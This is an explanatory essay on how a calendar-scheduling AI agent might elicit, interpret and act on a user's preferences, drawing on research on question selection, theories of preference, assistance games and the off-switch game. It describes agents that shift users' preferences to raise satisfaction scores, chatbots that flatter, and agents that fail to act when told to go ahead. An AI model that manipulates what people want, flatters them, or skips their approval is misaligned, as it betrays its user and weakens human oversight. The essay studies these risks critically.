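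REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. In the scheduling example, an answer that is right 60% of the time is worthless by itself. Two such answers, if their errors are independent, are together worth 0.2 a week, because the agent should switch to a spaced week if both indicate that the user values slack. An agent that looks only one question ahead would value the first question at zero and never reach the second. The experiments also used simulated users, and the researchers consider tests with real people an important next step.

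### How well do agents choose questions?

The calculation assumes that the agent has good questions to choose from and uses the answers well. In 2025, language models often failed at both. In the tests reported in *Personalized Reasoning*, attempts to personalise an answer often made it fit the user worse. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on these tests.

The models could ask each simulated user up to five questions before explaining the solution to a problem, but they asked only about 1.5 on average. Models that asked more tended to match the user's preferences better, although the benefit of an extra question was about four times as large for Google's Gemini models as for Anthropic's Claude models. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more improved the match on social reasoning tasks and reduced it on mathematics and science tasks.

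Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that models overcorrected, changing parts of an answer that had been fine. A calendar agent could make the same mistake. If a user says they like a pause after calls with clients, the agent might add one after every call and take away free time the user would rather have kept. The figures don't describe current models, since all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but they are a reason to test whether an agent's schedules improve after it has asked.

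An agent can choose better questions if it knows which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a method for new users with no history. CAPE first learns from the complete preference profiles of many other people. When a new user arrives, it asks the question whose answer should reveal most about the whole profile, updates its estimate of the profile with Bayes' rule, and repeats this up to five times. It then predicts the preferences it didn't ask about.

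The same could work for gaps. If, for example, 80% of people who value slack keep their lunch hour free, compared with 40% of those who like packed days, then a user saying that they keep lunch free raises the probability that they value slack from 30% to 46%. With the values in the example, that is enough to make the spaced week the better choice, although the agent has never mentioned gaps. A direct question about gaps would then be worth 2.15 a week instead of 1.8, because the agent is closer to the point where the two choices look equally good.

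Bose and colleagues scored each method on a scale from 0, for an answer that ignored the user's preferences, to 100, for one based on complete knowledge of them. CAPE averaged 80.8 across four subjects. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5, and one that was only told to ask informative questions scored between 18 and 31.

A system that asked nothing and assumed every user had average preferences scored between 72 and 82. Most of CAPE's score therefore came from knowing what people are generally like, and the five questions added about five points. Choosing the questions carefully instead of at random saved about one question per user. For a calendar agent, a sensible default might achieve more than a clever set of questions, but only if the designers know what most users want. It would still fail users who differ from the average, who have the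 most to gain from being asked.

CAPE adapted its questions to users' answers. When two users answered the same question differently, it chose different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, that model asked everyone the same questions. But the preferences in these tests were about how to explain things, the users were again simulated, and CAPE could ask only about criteria on a predefined list.

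### Finding a wish that is not on the list

An agent that works from a fixed list of concerns needs a way to add to it. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends investment portfolios and can add concerns during a conversation. It starts with at least two rounds of questions about what matters to the user. Then it mixes several kinds of question, including choices between two portfolios, comparisons of two concerns and questions about firm rules. If the user mentions something the system has no term for, the system can propose a new term and return to exploring.

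GUIDE accepts a new concern only if it can be calculated from known features of the options. A calendar agent with the same rule could add "number of gaps" as soon as a user mentioned needing a breather, because it can count the gaps in any schedule. It couldn't add "rest after tiring meetings", because a calendar doesn't record which meetings were tiring.

Tiwari and colleagues measured regret, the difference in value between the best portfolio for a simulated investor and the one the system recommended. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions, it was 0.038, more than 90% below both. GUIDE started with an advantage because it had learned from survey data about real investors.

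One version of GUIDE asked only for choices between two portfolios after it had finished exploring. It started at almost the same level as the version with the full mix of questions, which did as well or better for the first five rounds. After that, the full version's recommendations fluctuated, and for some investors the choices-only version ended with lower regret. The researchers think a late question of a different kind can disturb an estimate that was already good. For breathing room, this suggests that the agent should start with an open question about what makes a day go well, then use choices between concrete mornings to estimate w, and stop once the answers no longer change the schedule.

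The simulated investors had fixed preferences from the start, so the system only had to uncover them. But if a real user first hears the word "breather" when the agent asks about it, the question itself may make the user start to want one.

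## Do users have a settled preference for the agent to find?

Suppose a user tells the agent "I want gaps", and the agent starts keeping a quarter of an hour free after every call. Over the next two weeks, the user fills 15 of the 20 gaps with more calls. Perhaps the user didn't mean it, or meant it but couldn't stick to it. Or perhaps the user has no firm view, and favors gaps when talking about them but favors calls when a request arrives. More data alone won't settle which explanation is right, because the answer depends partly on what a preference is. Economists and philosophers have given at least four accounts, and each implies different advice for the agent.

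### Preference as a pattern of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility, which nobody knew how to measure, from economics and to work only with what people choose. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how this programme produced methods for building a utility function from a record of choices, much as an agent does when it estimates w, the value of one gap. Beck separates these methods from a bolder claim that many economists accept, that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices.

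If so, the user who fills 15 of 20 gaps mostly prefers the calls, whatever they typed two weeks earlier. The puzzle that Armstrong and Mindermann described also disappears. The user who likes packed mornings, the one who always does the opposite of what they want and the one who takes the first free slot all make the same choices, so they all have the same preference. But then we can't say that a packed calendar is good for one of them and bad for another, which is hard to accept if one of them ends every day exhausted.

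In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the view that preferences are choices. People act out of habit, impulse, duty or careful thought, and a theory that leaves motives out can cover all of these. Economists have also applied it to rats and pigeons. Thoma also argues that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be attitudes people hold. In one example, someone drinks coffee on an ordinary morning because they like the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. To treat these choices as consistent, a decision theorist has to distinguish coffee on a day with an important meeting from coffee on a day without one, and few people think in such terms. They have broader attitudes, such as liking coffee and wanting to be calm, which an observer can infer from their choices.

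Describing the options in this much detail can also remove an apparent conflict between words and actions. Suppose clients asked for 15 of the 20 gaps, and nobody asked for the other five, which the user left empty. This user ranks clients above gaps, and gaps above an earlier finish. The agent should keep scheduling gaps and let clients book them. It has no reason to think the user was insincere.

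Beck raises two objections to the view. One is that choices reveal nothing about a person's preferences unless the observer also knows what the person believes. If Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a spoonful, an observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that the theory has to describe options as the person sees them, but argues that it can still treat preferences as choices between those options. A user who fills a gap with a call they expect to last five minutes has chosen a five-minute call, even if it lasts 15.

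The other objection is that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it. If a preference were only a pattern of choices, "the user packs the morning because they prefer packed mornings" would just mean that the user packs the morning because they pack it. Beck adds that economists can ignore the details of psychology without reducing preferences to choices, by treating a preference as whatever inner state plays a certain role in causing behaviour.

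A pattern in the user's choices may be all the agent needs to predict what the user will do with the next free quarter-hour. But the agent also decides which quarter-hours to protect. To do that well, it has to be able to treat some of the user's choices as mistakes, and it has no grounds for doing so if the user's preferences are defined as whatever the user chooses.

### Preference as a state of mind

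The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has criticised equating preference with choice since *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of Sen's points, as *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains it, is that behaviour can "reveal" a preference only if there is some inner state to reveal. Behaviour may not reveal that state, because people sometimes act to hide what they want. For example, a user who wants breathing room might still fill every gap that colleagues can see, so as not to look idle.

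Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, goes further and argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* illustrates this with a guest who is too polite to take the last apple. The guest takes nothing from a bowl of one apple, but takes an apple from a bowl of two. This looks like a contradiction, because the guest rejects an apple from the shorter list of options and picks the same apple from the longer one. Similarly, a user who shares interview slots with a colleague might give up the only slot that follows a break, but take one when there are two. An agent that didn't take manners into account could conclude that the user's wish for breaks changes at random.

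In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons. Scientists can't observe either directly, but they have good reason to think both are real and explain what they do observe. On this view, the user's statement and the 15 filled gaps are both evidence of the preference, and either can mislead.

This view doesn't always favour what the user says over what they do. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2012 that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking based on everything the person considers relevant. A user who fills a gap out of duty to a client may, all things considered, prefer to fill it. When that user says "I want gaps", they are then describing only one of the considerations in that ranking, and they may be sincere and still want the agent to accept the call.

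### What the user would want if informed

People can also rank options badly because they don't know enough. A user might fill the gap at 10:30 without realising that they make more mistakes in the afternoon after mornings without a gap. The agent could therefore aim for what the user would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes this idea among eight possible standards for an AI system. It calls the idea "privileged reward" because one utility function has authority over all the others the person might have. Its examples are attempts to correct for people's biases, like the model by Evans and colleagues that inferred a preference for the vegetarian café, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought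 better.

It is hard to decide which improved version of the user the agent should consult. A user who fully understood the effects of tiredness might protect every gap, but the same user might fill them all if they fully understood how promotions work at their company. The agent can't choose between these versions from calendar data alone, however much it has, because the choice requires a judgment about what matters in the user's life. Nobody can observe the informed user either. The agent can show the actual user some of the missing facts, such as how often their calls overran last month, and see whether they change their mind, but it would be choosing which facts to show.

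### Preferences that people build as they decide

The three accounts so far assume that the user has a preference before the agent looks for it, or would have one if they knew more. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two questions that should produce the same ranking produce opposite ones. In the best-known case, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second.

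A calendar agent could produce a reversal by asking two reasonable questions about the four half-hour meetings. Suppose a user sees the packed and spaced mornings side by side and picks the spaced one, which implies that w is above 0.25 hours. The agent then asks how many minutes of free afternoon they would give up for each gap, and they say ten. That puts w at about 0.17 hours, so they should have picked the packed morning. The pictures may have drawn the user's attention to how crowded the packed morning looked, and the second question to time. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures give different orderings.

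Users may have settled preferences, but only with limited precision. Someone who would give up an hour for a break after three hours of calls, however the agent put the question, has a preference in any useful sense. The same person may have no fixed answer when asked to give up between 10 and 20 minutes for each gap, and the agent's question then helps to determine the answer. MeetMate's users sometimes realised that they cared about something only while judging a suggestion, and they could have been discovering a preference or forming one.

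The table shows what each account advises when a user says "I want gaps" and keeps filling them.

| What a preference is | How the agent should treat the statement | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of choice | As a poor guide if it doesn't predict what the user does | Protect gaps only in circumstances where the user tends to keep them |
| A state of mind | As evidence, alongside the filled gaps | Find out why the user filled them before deciding which to believe |
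| What the user would want if informed | As a judgement that may lack important facts | Show the user what filling the gaps has led to, then ask again |
| Something built during the decision | As one answer, which another question might have changed | Ask in more than one way, and help the user settle on a rule |

The agent can use different rows for different purposes. It can use the first to predict that the user will accept the next client call, but may still need the second to work out whether accepting the call is a problem.

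### How steady are people's preferences about AI answers?

Two studies from 2026 tested how well people's general statements about their preferences match their ratings of particular AI answers. The numbers do not apply to calendars, but the studies show what can happen when researchers compare several measures of the same person's preferences.

The studies use PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave, then talked to several language models and rated the answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back in September 2025. By then, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Even so, when shown their 2023 statements, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. This may overstate how stable their preferences were, since people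 easily agree with something sensible they wrote themselves. When offered the chance to edit their statements, 47% did, mostly in small ways.

Individual judgements were much less consistent. Participants talked to four models at a time, then scored and ranked them. The model they scored highest was the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though they made both judgements in the same sitting. Guessing would have produced a match 25% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model a participant replied to first or how much they wrote to each, agreed with these explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time, so an agent that learned from such behaviour alone would often have picked the wrong favourite.

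In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people in the original PRISM data. Before talking to any model, participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it.

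The result depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases to measure safety, people's stated priorities had no detectable effect on average. The priorities did matter when the researchers used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer. For example, people who put creativity first tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. They apparently meant something by "creative" that the text measure didn't capture. A user who asks for "a calmer day" may likewise mean something real that the number of gaps doesn't measure well.

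Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but participants' general priorities were a poor guide to how much weight they gave it. This suggests that a concrete remark such as "that call needed ten minutes after it" might help a calendar agent more than a general remark about wellbeing, although the study did not look at calls.

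Chen and colleagues then tested whether personal information helped predict which of two answers someone would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8% of the time.

| Change to the model that treats everyone alike | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
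| Add stated priorities, linked to others' impressions of the models | +0.02 |
| Add requests from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a better statistical method, with no personal information | +1.11 |

No kind of personal information raised accuracy by more than 0.13 points, while a stronger model of people in general added 1.11. Similarly, in *PRISM-X*, a language model trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.33 points higher than a generic one on a 100-point scale, and also training it on the individual's ratings added only about 1.5 more.

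People may still differ even though these gains are small. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people put on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But estimates from two random halves of a person's conversations were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, and when the researchers simulated people with stable preferences and equally short records, the correlations were just as low. So a stable preference can be nearly impossible to estimate from a short record. A calendar agent may see many more decisions per user, but no comparable study has tested whether that is enough.

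### When the agent changes what it measures

An agent that works for someone for years also affects what that person wants. Its questions can create a wish for breaks, and its defaults can become habits. If the agent always leaves 15 minutes after a call, the user may start taking a short walk then, and after a few months would give up more of the afternoon to keep that walk than they would have at first. If the agent packs mornings by default, colleagues come to expect the user to be free right after a call, and asking for a gap becomes more awkward.

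People also adapt to what they get. Sen calls wishes that people have fitted to their circumstances adaptive preferences. IEA's *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, a critical piece from a British free-market think tank, summarises the idea as people accepting their lot and expecting less. Sen's examples involve oppression, such as unequal treatment of women within a household, and a crowded calendar is far milder. But the same process could mislead an agent. A user who gets packed weeks for three months may stop expecting anything else and leave the schedule unchanged, and an agent that treats unedited weeks as approval would count this as success.

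The critics worry about paternalism, because an agent that can dismiss a user's contentment as mere adaptation can override anyone. Some people come to like busy mornings, and they may be as content as those who have given up hoping for gaps. Giving the user one week with gaps in the schedule might help tell the two groups apart, since someone who had only given up would probably welcome it. But that week could also create a new wish for gaps.

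There is some evidence that people and AI systems influence each other even within a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that when a model's reply was more flattering and agreeable, the person's next message tended to be slightly more so too, and that people's messages had the same effect on the model's replies. Models trained on people's ratings were more flattering than the generic model, and participants tended to rate flattering answers higher.

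*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from effects like these that if interaction helps to form preferences, a score for satisfying them can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that gets agreement by shaping what they want.

### Why shifting a preference can pay

Training that rewards satisfied users over a long enough period is enough to make an agent shift their preferences, even if it has no intention to manipulate them. In the earlier example, a user who values slack gets 8 from a spaced week and 2 from a packed one, while a user who likes packed days gets 10 from a packed week. Suppose four packed weeks in a row turn the first kind of user into the second.

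The agent scores 8 points a week for scheduling spaced weeks. For packed weeks, it scores 2 points in each of the first four weeks and 10 in every week after that. The packed schedule is 24 points behind after four weeks, then gains 2 points a week and catches up at the end of week 16. Over a year, it earns 488 points, compared with 416 for the spaced schedule. The agent therefore scores higher by getting the user to accept packed weeks, even though nobody told it to do that.

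The same thing happened in a simulation that Carroll and other colleagues ran for *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained one recommender system to satisfy simulated users as their preferences changed, and another with a penalty for shifting those preferences. They then scored each system's recommendations in three ways.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
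|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time, after the system's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the users would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without a penalty scored clearly higher on current satisfaction, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The researchers built the simulated users so that recommendations could change their preferences, so the experiment can't show how easily real people's preferences shift. It does show that a designer who looked only at current satisfaction would pick the wrong system.

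### Which version of the user should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine the problem more generally, with a model in which the person's utility function can change, including in response to the AI system's actions. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100. After the first exposure he believes the theories and rates each further one at 100, so the system's total score is positive from the third exposure onwards.

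An obvious remedy is to fix whose preferences count. The table applies three of the candidates to the year of packed or spaced weeks.

| Who judges the year | Spaced weeks | Packed weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The user as they are each week | 416 | 488 |
| The user at the start of the year | 416 | 104 |
| The user that the schedule has produced by the end of the year | 416 | 520 |

Using the earlier self's preferences gives the intuitively right answer here, but it ignores the good reasons people have for changing. If the user had started the year fond of packed days and then become a parent, the agent would go on packing the calendar against their present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving the earlier self can also make the later one miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could push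 him into becoming one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but his original ambition still gives the assistant reason to keep him a poet.

The user's later self has more experience, but if only that self's judgment counts, the agent faces no penalty for changing the user to win approval. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. They think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it, is close to this standard, and that this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

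The agent could also serve the preferences that the user would have developed without it. This standard allows for natural change but gives no weight to change that the agent caused. However, the agent would have to estimate something that never happened. If colleagues would have packed the calendar anyway, the user might have adapted to that, and the standard would then favour packed weeks. The standard also rules out improvements that depend on the agent. It gives the agent no reason to suggest gaps to a user who would never have tried them alone, even though that user might be glad of the suggestion.

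Judging the agent over a shorter period removes some of the incentive. In the calendar example, packing the weeks improves the agent's score only if the score covers more than 16 weeks. But some harmful influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, and a score that covers only today leaves out the lost trust.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which every version of the user must rate the agent's conduct at least as highly as having no agent. Suppose a self that values slack rates the weeks the user arranges alone at 5, and a self that likes packed days rates them at 8. Spaced weeks, rated 8 and 6, fail because the second self prefers the weeks arranged alone, and packed weeks, rated 2 and 10, fail because the first self does. The agent may then have to do nothing, unless it finds something that suits both, perhaps cutting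 each meeting to 25 minutes. The researchers conclude that all eight of their standards either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

### Should the agent aim at preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system serves one person well simply by satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible. They argue that people form preferences from their values, and that ranking those preferences loses much of what the values mean. Some values may not fit on a common scale, so a user may have no answer to how much rest a client's goodwill is worth. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should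 agree on those standards.

For a calendar, this would mean acting something like a good human assistant, who warns the boss about an exhausting day and doesn't wear down their wish for breaks to make scheduling easier. An assistant who did wear it down would be doing the job badly, even if the boss ended up satisfied. By this standard, we can fault the year of packed weeks without deciding which version of the user is the real one.

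Defenders of preferences can reply that this criticism applies only to crude preferences. If a preference is a total evaluation in Hausman's sense, it already takes into account whatever the person values, including rest, duty and the goodwill of clients. That answers part of the objection, but it assumes the user has weighed these things against each other, and Slovic's evidence suggests that people often haven't until someone asks.

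A more practical reply is that a role leaves most of the details open. "A good assistant respects the boss's need for rest" doesn't settle whether this boss wants three gaps on Tuesday morning or none. The diary participant who liked two-hour blocks and the one who needed five minutes between meetings could have equally good assistants who scheduled in opposite ways. The agent would still have to estimate w, and the role would mainly limit how it did so, for example by ruling out schedules whose benefit came from changing the user.

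People also disagree about what the role requires, and some of them have more power than others. An employer that paid for the agent might think a good assistant keeps the calendar full.

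## How should the agent act on an uncertain guess?

A calendar agent often has to schedule a morning before it is sure what its user wants. It may estimate an 80% chance that the user would like four half-hour meetings back to back, while six colleagues are waiting for an invitation. It can act on its guess, do something the user can easily reverse, or wait for approval. To choose well, it has to consider both how likely a mistake is and how hard it would be to undo.

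### Working for a goal the agent doesn't fully know

In an assistance game, a person and an agent receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines this game. For the calendar, the reward is U and the unknown is w, the value of one gap. The agent gains from learning w, and the user gains from teaching it, because the agent can then schedule better days.

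Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this isn't generally the best way to behave in an assistance game. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.48 and a staple at 0.52 would make two staples if working alone, worth 1.04, but a robot that saw this might make 90 staples, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the two are almost equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50.

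A calendar user might similarly move a meeting to create a gap on a quiet day, when it hardly matters, so that the agent learns to leave gaps on busy days. An agent that assumed the user was only fixing that day's schedule would conclude that the user wants gaps even on quiet days.

The agent also doesn't need to keep everything it has seen. In an assistance game, it can act as well as possible using only the current situation and its probabilities for the user's preferences. A calendar agent could in principle keep only its estimate of w, but it would need the old calendars if it later discovered that its formula lacked an important term.

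### Letting the user overrule the agent

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that a person can stop. The robot can act at once, propose the action and let the person stop it, or switch itself off. If the person stops the robot exactly when the action would be harmful, proposing is never worse than the other choices, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

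Suppose a calendar agent is considering replacing a spaced week with a packed one. As in the earlier example, a user who likes packed days would gain 4 units and one who values slack would lose 6. If the agent is 70% confident that its user likes packed days, making the change is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. Letting the user reject the change before it takes effect is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because a user who values slack would reject it and lose nothing. This is 1.8 more than making the change without asking, which is also what a reliable answer to a question was worth, since a rejection gives the agent the same information.

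The advantage shrinks if the agent is more confident or if the user sometimes approves a bad plan or rejects a good one. A negative number in the table means the agent expects to do better by not giving the user the choice.

| Agent's confidence that the user likes packed days | User never errs | User errs 10% of the time | User errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.8 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
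| 95% | 0.3 | −0.11 | −0.52 |
| 99.5% | 0.03 | −0.37 | −0.77 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an agent whose belief about the value of an action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of letting the person decide = σ²s − |μ|c

Here s measures how much more likely the person is to approve an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that they overrule the agent's best guess. If the person's decisions were unrelated to the action's value, s would be zero and the agent could only lose by waiting for them. An agent is therefore sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

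An agent may be confident for bad reasons. The agent that ignored the superior's rank was 99.5% sure that its user liked packed days, when the right probability was about 8%. If it also thought that the user errs 10% of the time, it would pack the week without asking and lose an average of about 5.2 units. Letting the user decide would have reduced the average loss to about 0.3 units.

Designers can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the agent has more actions to choose from. A calendar agent has thousands of ways to arrange four meetings, so if it treated them all as equally promising, it would rarely propose a good one.

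Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. For example, a user in a hurry might say "put the call at 10:30" and lose the only gap in the morning, while an agent that knew the user well would suggest 10:45. But the robot does worse when its model leaves out something the person cares about. An agent whose model has no term for gaps would treat every request for one as a mistake and might try to talk the user out of it. The researchers suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but lean towards obeying.

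### Packing, holding or proposing

For the four meetings, suppose the agent considers two possibilities, w = 0.5 and w = 0.1. A user with w = 0.5 who gets the packed morning loses the equivalent of 45 minutes of unbroken time. A user with w = 0.1 who gets the spaced morning loses 27 minutes. The agent has three options:

- **Pack the morning.** The agent confirms all four meetings back to back. To add gaps later, the user would have to move three meetings with six people in each. Assume this is more trouble than it's worth, so a user who wanted gaps puts up with the packed morning and loses 45 minutes.
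- **Hold tentative gaps.** The agent plans the spaced morning but doesn't send the invitations until the user has had a chance to look. A user who doesn't want the gaps can release them with one tap, at a cost of perhaps 3 minutes in attention.
- **Propose both versions.** The agent asks the user to choose, which takes 6 minutes of attention whatever the user prefers.

The table shows the average loss in minutes. The column for gaps the user never releases covers people who don't look at the plan in time.

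| Chance that the user wants gaps | Pack | Hold gaps, user releases unwanted ones | Hold gaps, user never releases them | Propose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 25.7 | 6 |
| 20% | 9 | 2.4 | 21.6 | 6 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 6 |

If users never released gaps, the agent should pack the morning whenever it was more than 62.5% sure the user wanted that. If users do release the gaps they don't want, it should pack only when it is about 94% sure. The agent has the same evidence about the user in both cases, and the threshold is higher in the second only because users can easily undo an unwanted gap.

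Proposing both versions works well when the agent can't count on the user to look. If there is a 20% chance that the user wants gaps, proposing both is better than holding the gaps when a user who doesn't want them would release them less than about 81% of the time.

The gaps are only this easy to remove before the invitations go out. Once six people have accepted a 9:45 meeting, deleting the gap before it doesn't make the meeting earlier or free any time in the afternoon. The user can still use those 15 minutes for email or a short call, but adding a gap to a packed morning of confirmed meetings would mean asking other people to reschedule.

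People who used the seminar-scheduling agent in *DoubleAgents* made a similar distinction between steps they could take back and steps they couldn't, such as sending an invitation to a famous professor. By the end of the study, the ten participants rated their comfort with letting the agent draft emails at nearly 6.8 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to only 4.3.

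### What caution costs

Holding a tentative gap is harmless only if nobody else wants the time. In the spaced morning, the last three meetings start 15, 30 and 45 minutes later than in the packed one, and a colleague who is free only until 11:00 can't attend the last meeting. Suppose holding the gaps creates a 10% chance of losing a client meeting that is worth two hours to the user, which adds 12 minutes to the average loss. If there is a 20% chance that the user wants gaps, the average loss is then 14.4 minutes for holding them, compared with 9 for packing the morning.

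A gap that helps the user can also make colleagues wait. If it gives the user a net benefit of 15 minutes but the wait is as bad as losing 3 minutes for each of six colleagues, the group is 3 minutes worse off. A personal agent works for one person, but an employer might want it to consider all seven. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that serve several people with different preferences, who may have a reason to mislead the agent. For example, a colleague could get an earlier slot by claiming that 9:30 is the only possible time. The paper examines how far people will still mislead a robot when doing so means first choosing something worse for themselves. If colleagues had to show their preferences by taking awkward slots, exaggerating would be less attractive.

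An agent can also be too cautious by not doing what the user asked, such as leaving drafts unsent when the user told it to book the meetings. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days. In tasks where the user wanted the agent to go ahead without asking, the agents made no valid attempt to do so 77% of the time. Even Claude Opus 5, which did the tasks best overall, failed to act in 46% of these cases. The models ran with reasoning turned off, so these figures may overstate the problem.

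### Wishes that apply only sometimes

A user may want gaps after client calls but not after team meetings. Suppose an agent has seen 20 meetings of each kind, and the user kept a gap after 18 of the client calls and two of the team meetings, giving up a quarter-hour each time. Overall, the user kept a gap half the time, so an agent that ignored the kind of meeting would put w at 0.25 and conclude that the user doesn't care either way. If β = 3, separate estimates give w = 0.98 after client calls and −0.48 after team meetings. However, an agent that divided the same 40 meetings into eight kinds would have only about five examples of each. It can reduce this problem by starting every kind at the overall estimate and adjusting each one as evidence accumulates.

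*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can connect a preference to the right context. The benchmark has 756 simulated histories. In one, a researcher wants papers to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and on computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The model reads eight earlier conversations, in which the user reveals the preference through feedback but never states it directly. It then has to infer what the user will want in a new request.

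None of the ten models did this reliably. About half of what the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inferred matched the user's actual preference (49.1% precision), and it found about two-thirds of what the preference contained (64.6% recall). When it was given only the conversations from the relevant context, precision rose to 69.6% and recall to 84.5%, so choosing the right evidence was a large part of the difficulty. In a sample of 50 poor answers from DeepSeek-R1, 86% used a preference from the wrong context. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison suggests that a calendar agent should look first at what the user did around similar meetings.

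A model may apply a preference even when it can tell that the preference doesn't fit. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models which of a user's stored preferences suited a given situation. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B correctly identified 99% of the preferences it should ignore. But when it had to write a response instead, a judging model scored the presence of those same preferences at 9.44 out of 10. Merely telling a model that it would have to write an answer made it more inclined to apply preferences, though it could still largely tell which ones fitted.

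When Jang and colleagues had Gemma label each preference before answering, the score for unwanted preferences fell to 1.83. But the score for following the preferences that applied also fell, from 8.23 to 6.81. A calendar agent could first decide which preferences apply to a meeting, then pass only those to the part that writes the schedule. The study used fairly small open models, and larger ones may behave differently. Memory can also make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring in personal details where they don't belong, and assistants with a memory scored 26% to 61% below the same assistants without one.

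### Wishes that have ended

Suppose a user falls ill in March and asks for a gap after every call. In June they mention training for a half-marathon. The agent should at least suspect that they no longer need the gaps, even though they never say so.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios of this type. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified such changes about 81% of the time when asked directly whether the old information still held. Its responses took the change into account in 63% of ordinary requests, such as one for a commuting plan. When the request assumed nothing had changed, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan, its responses challenged the assumption only 22% of the time.

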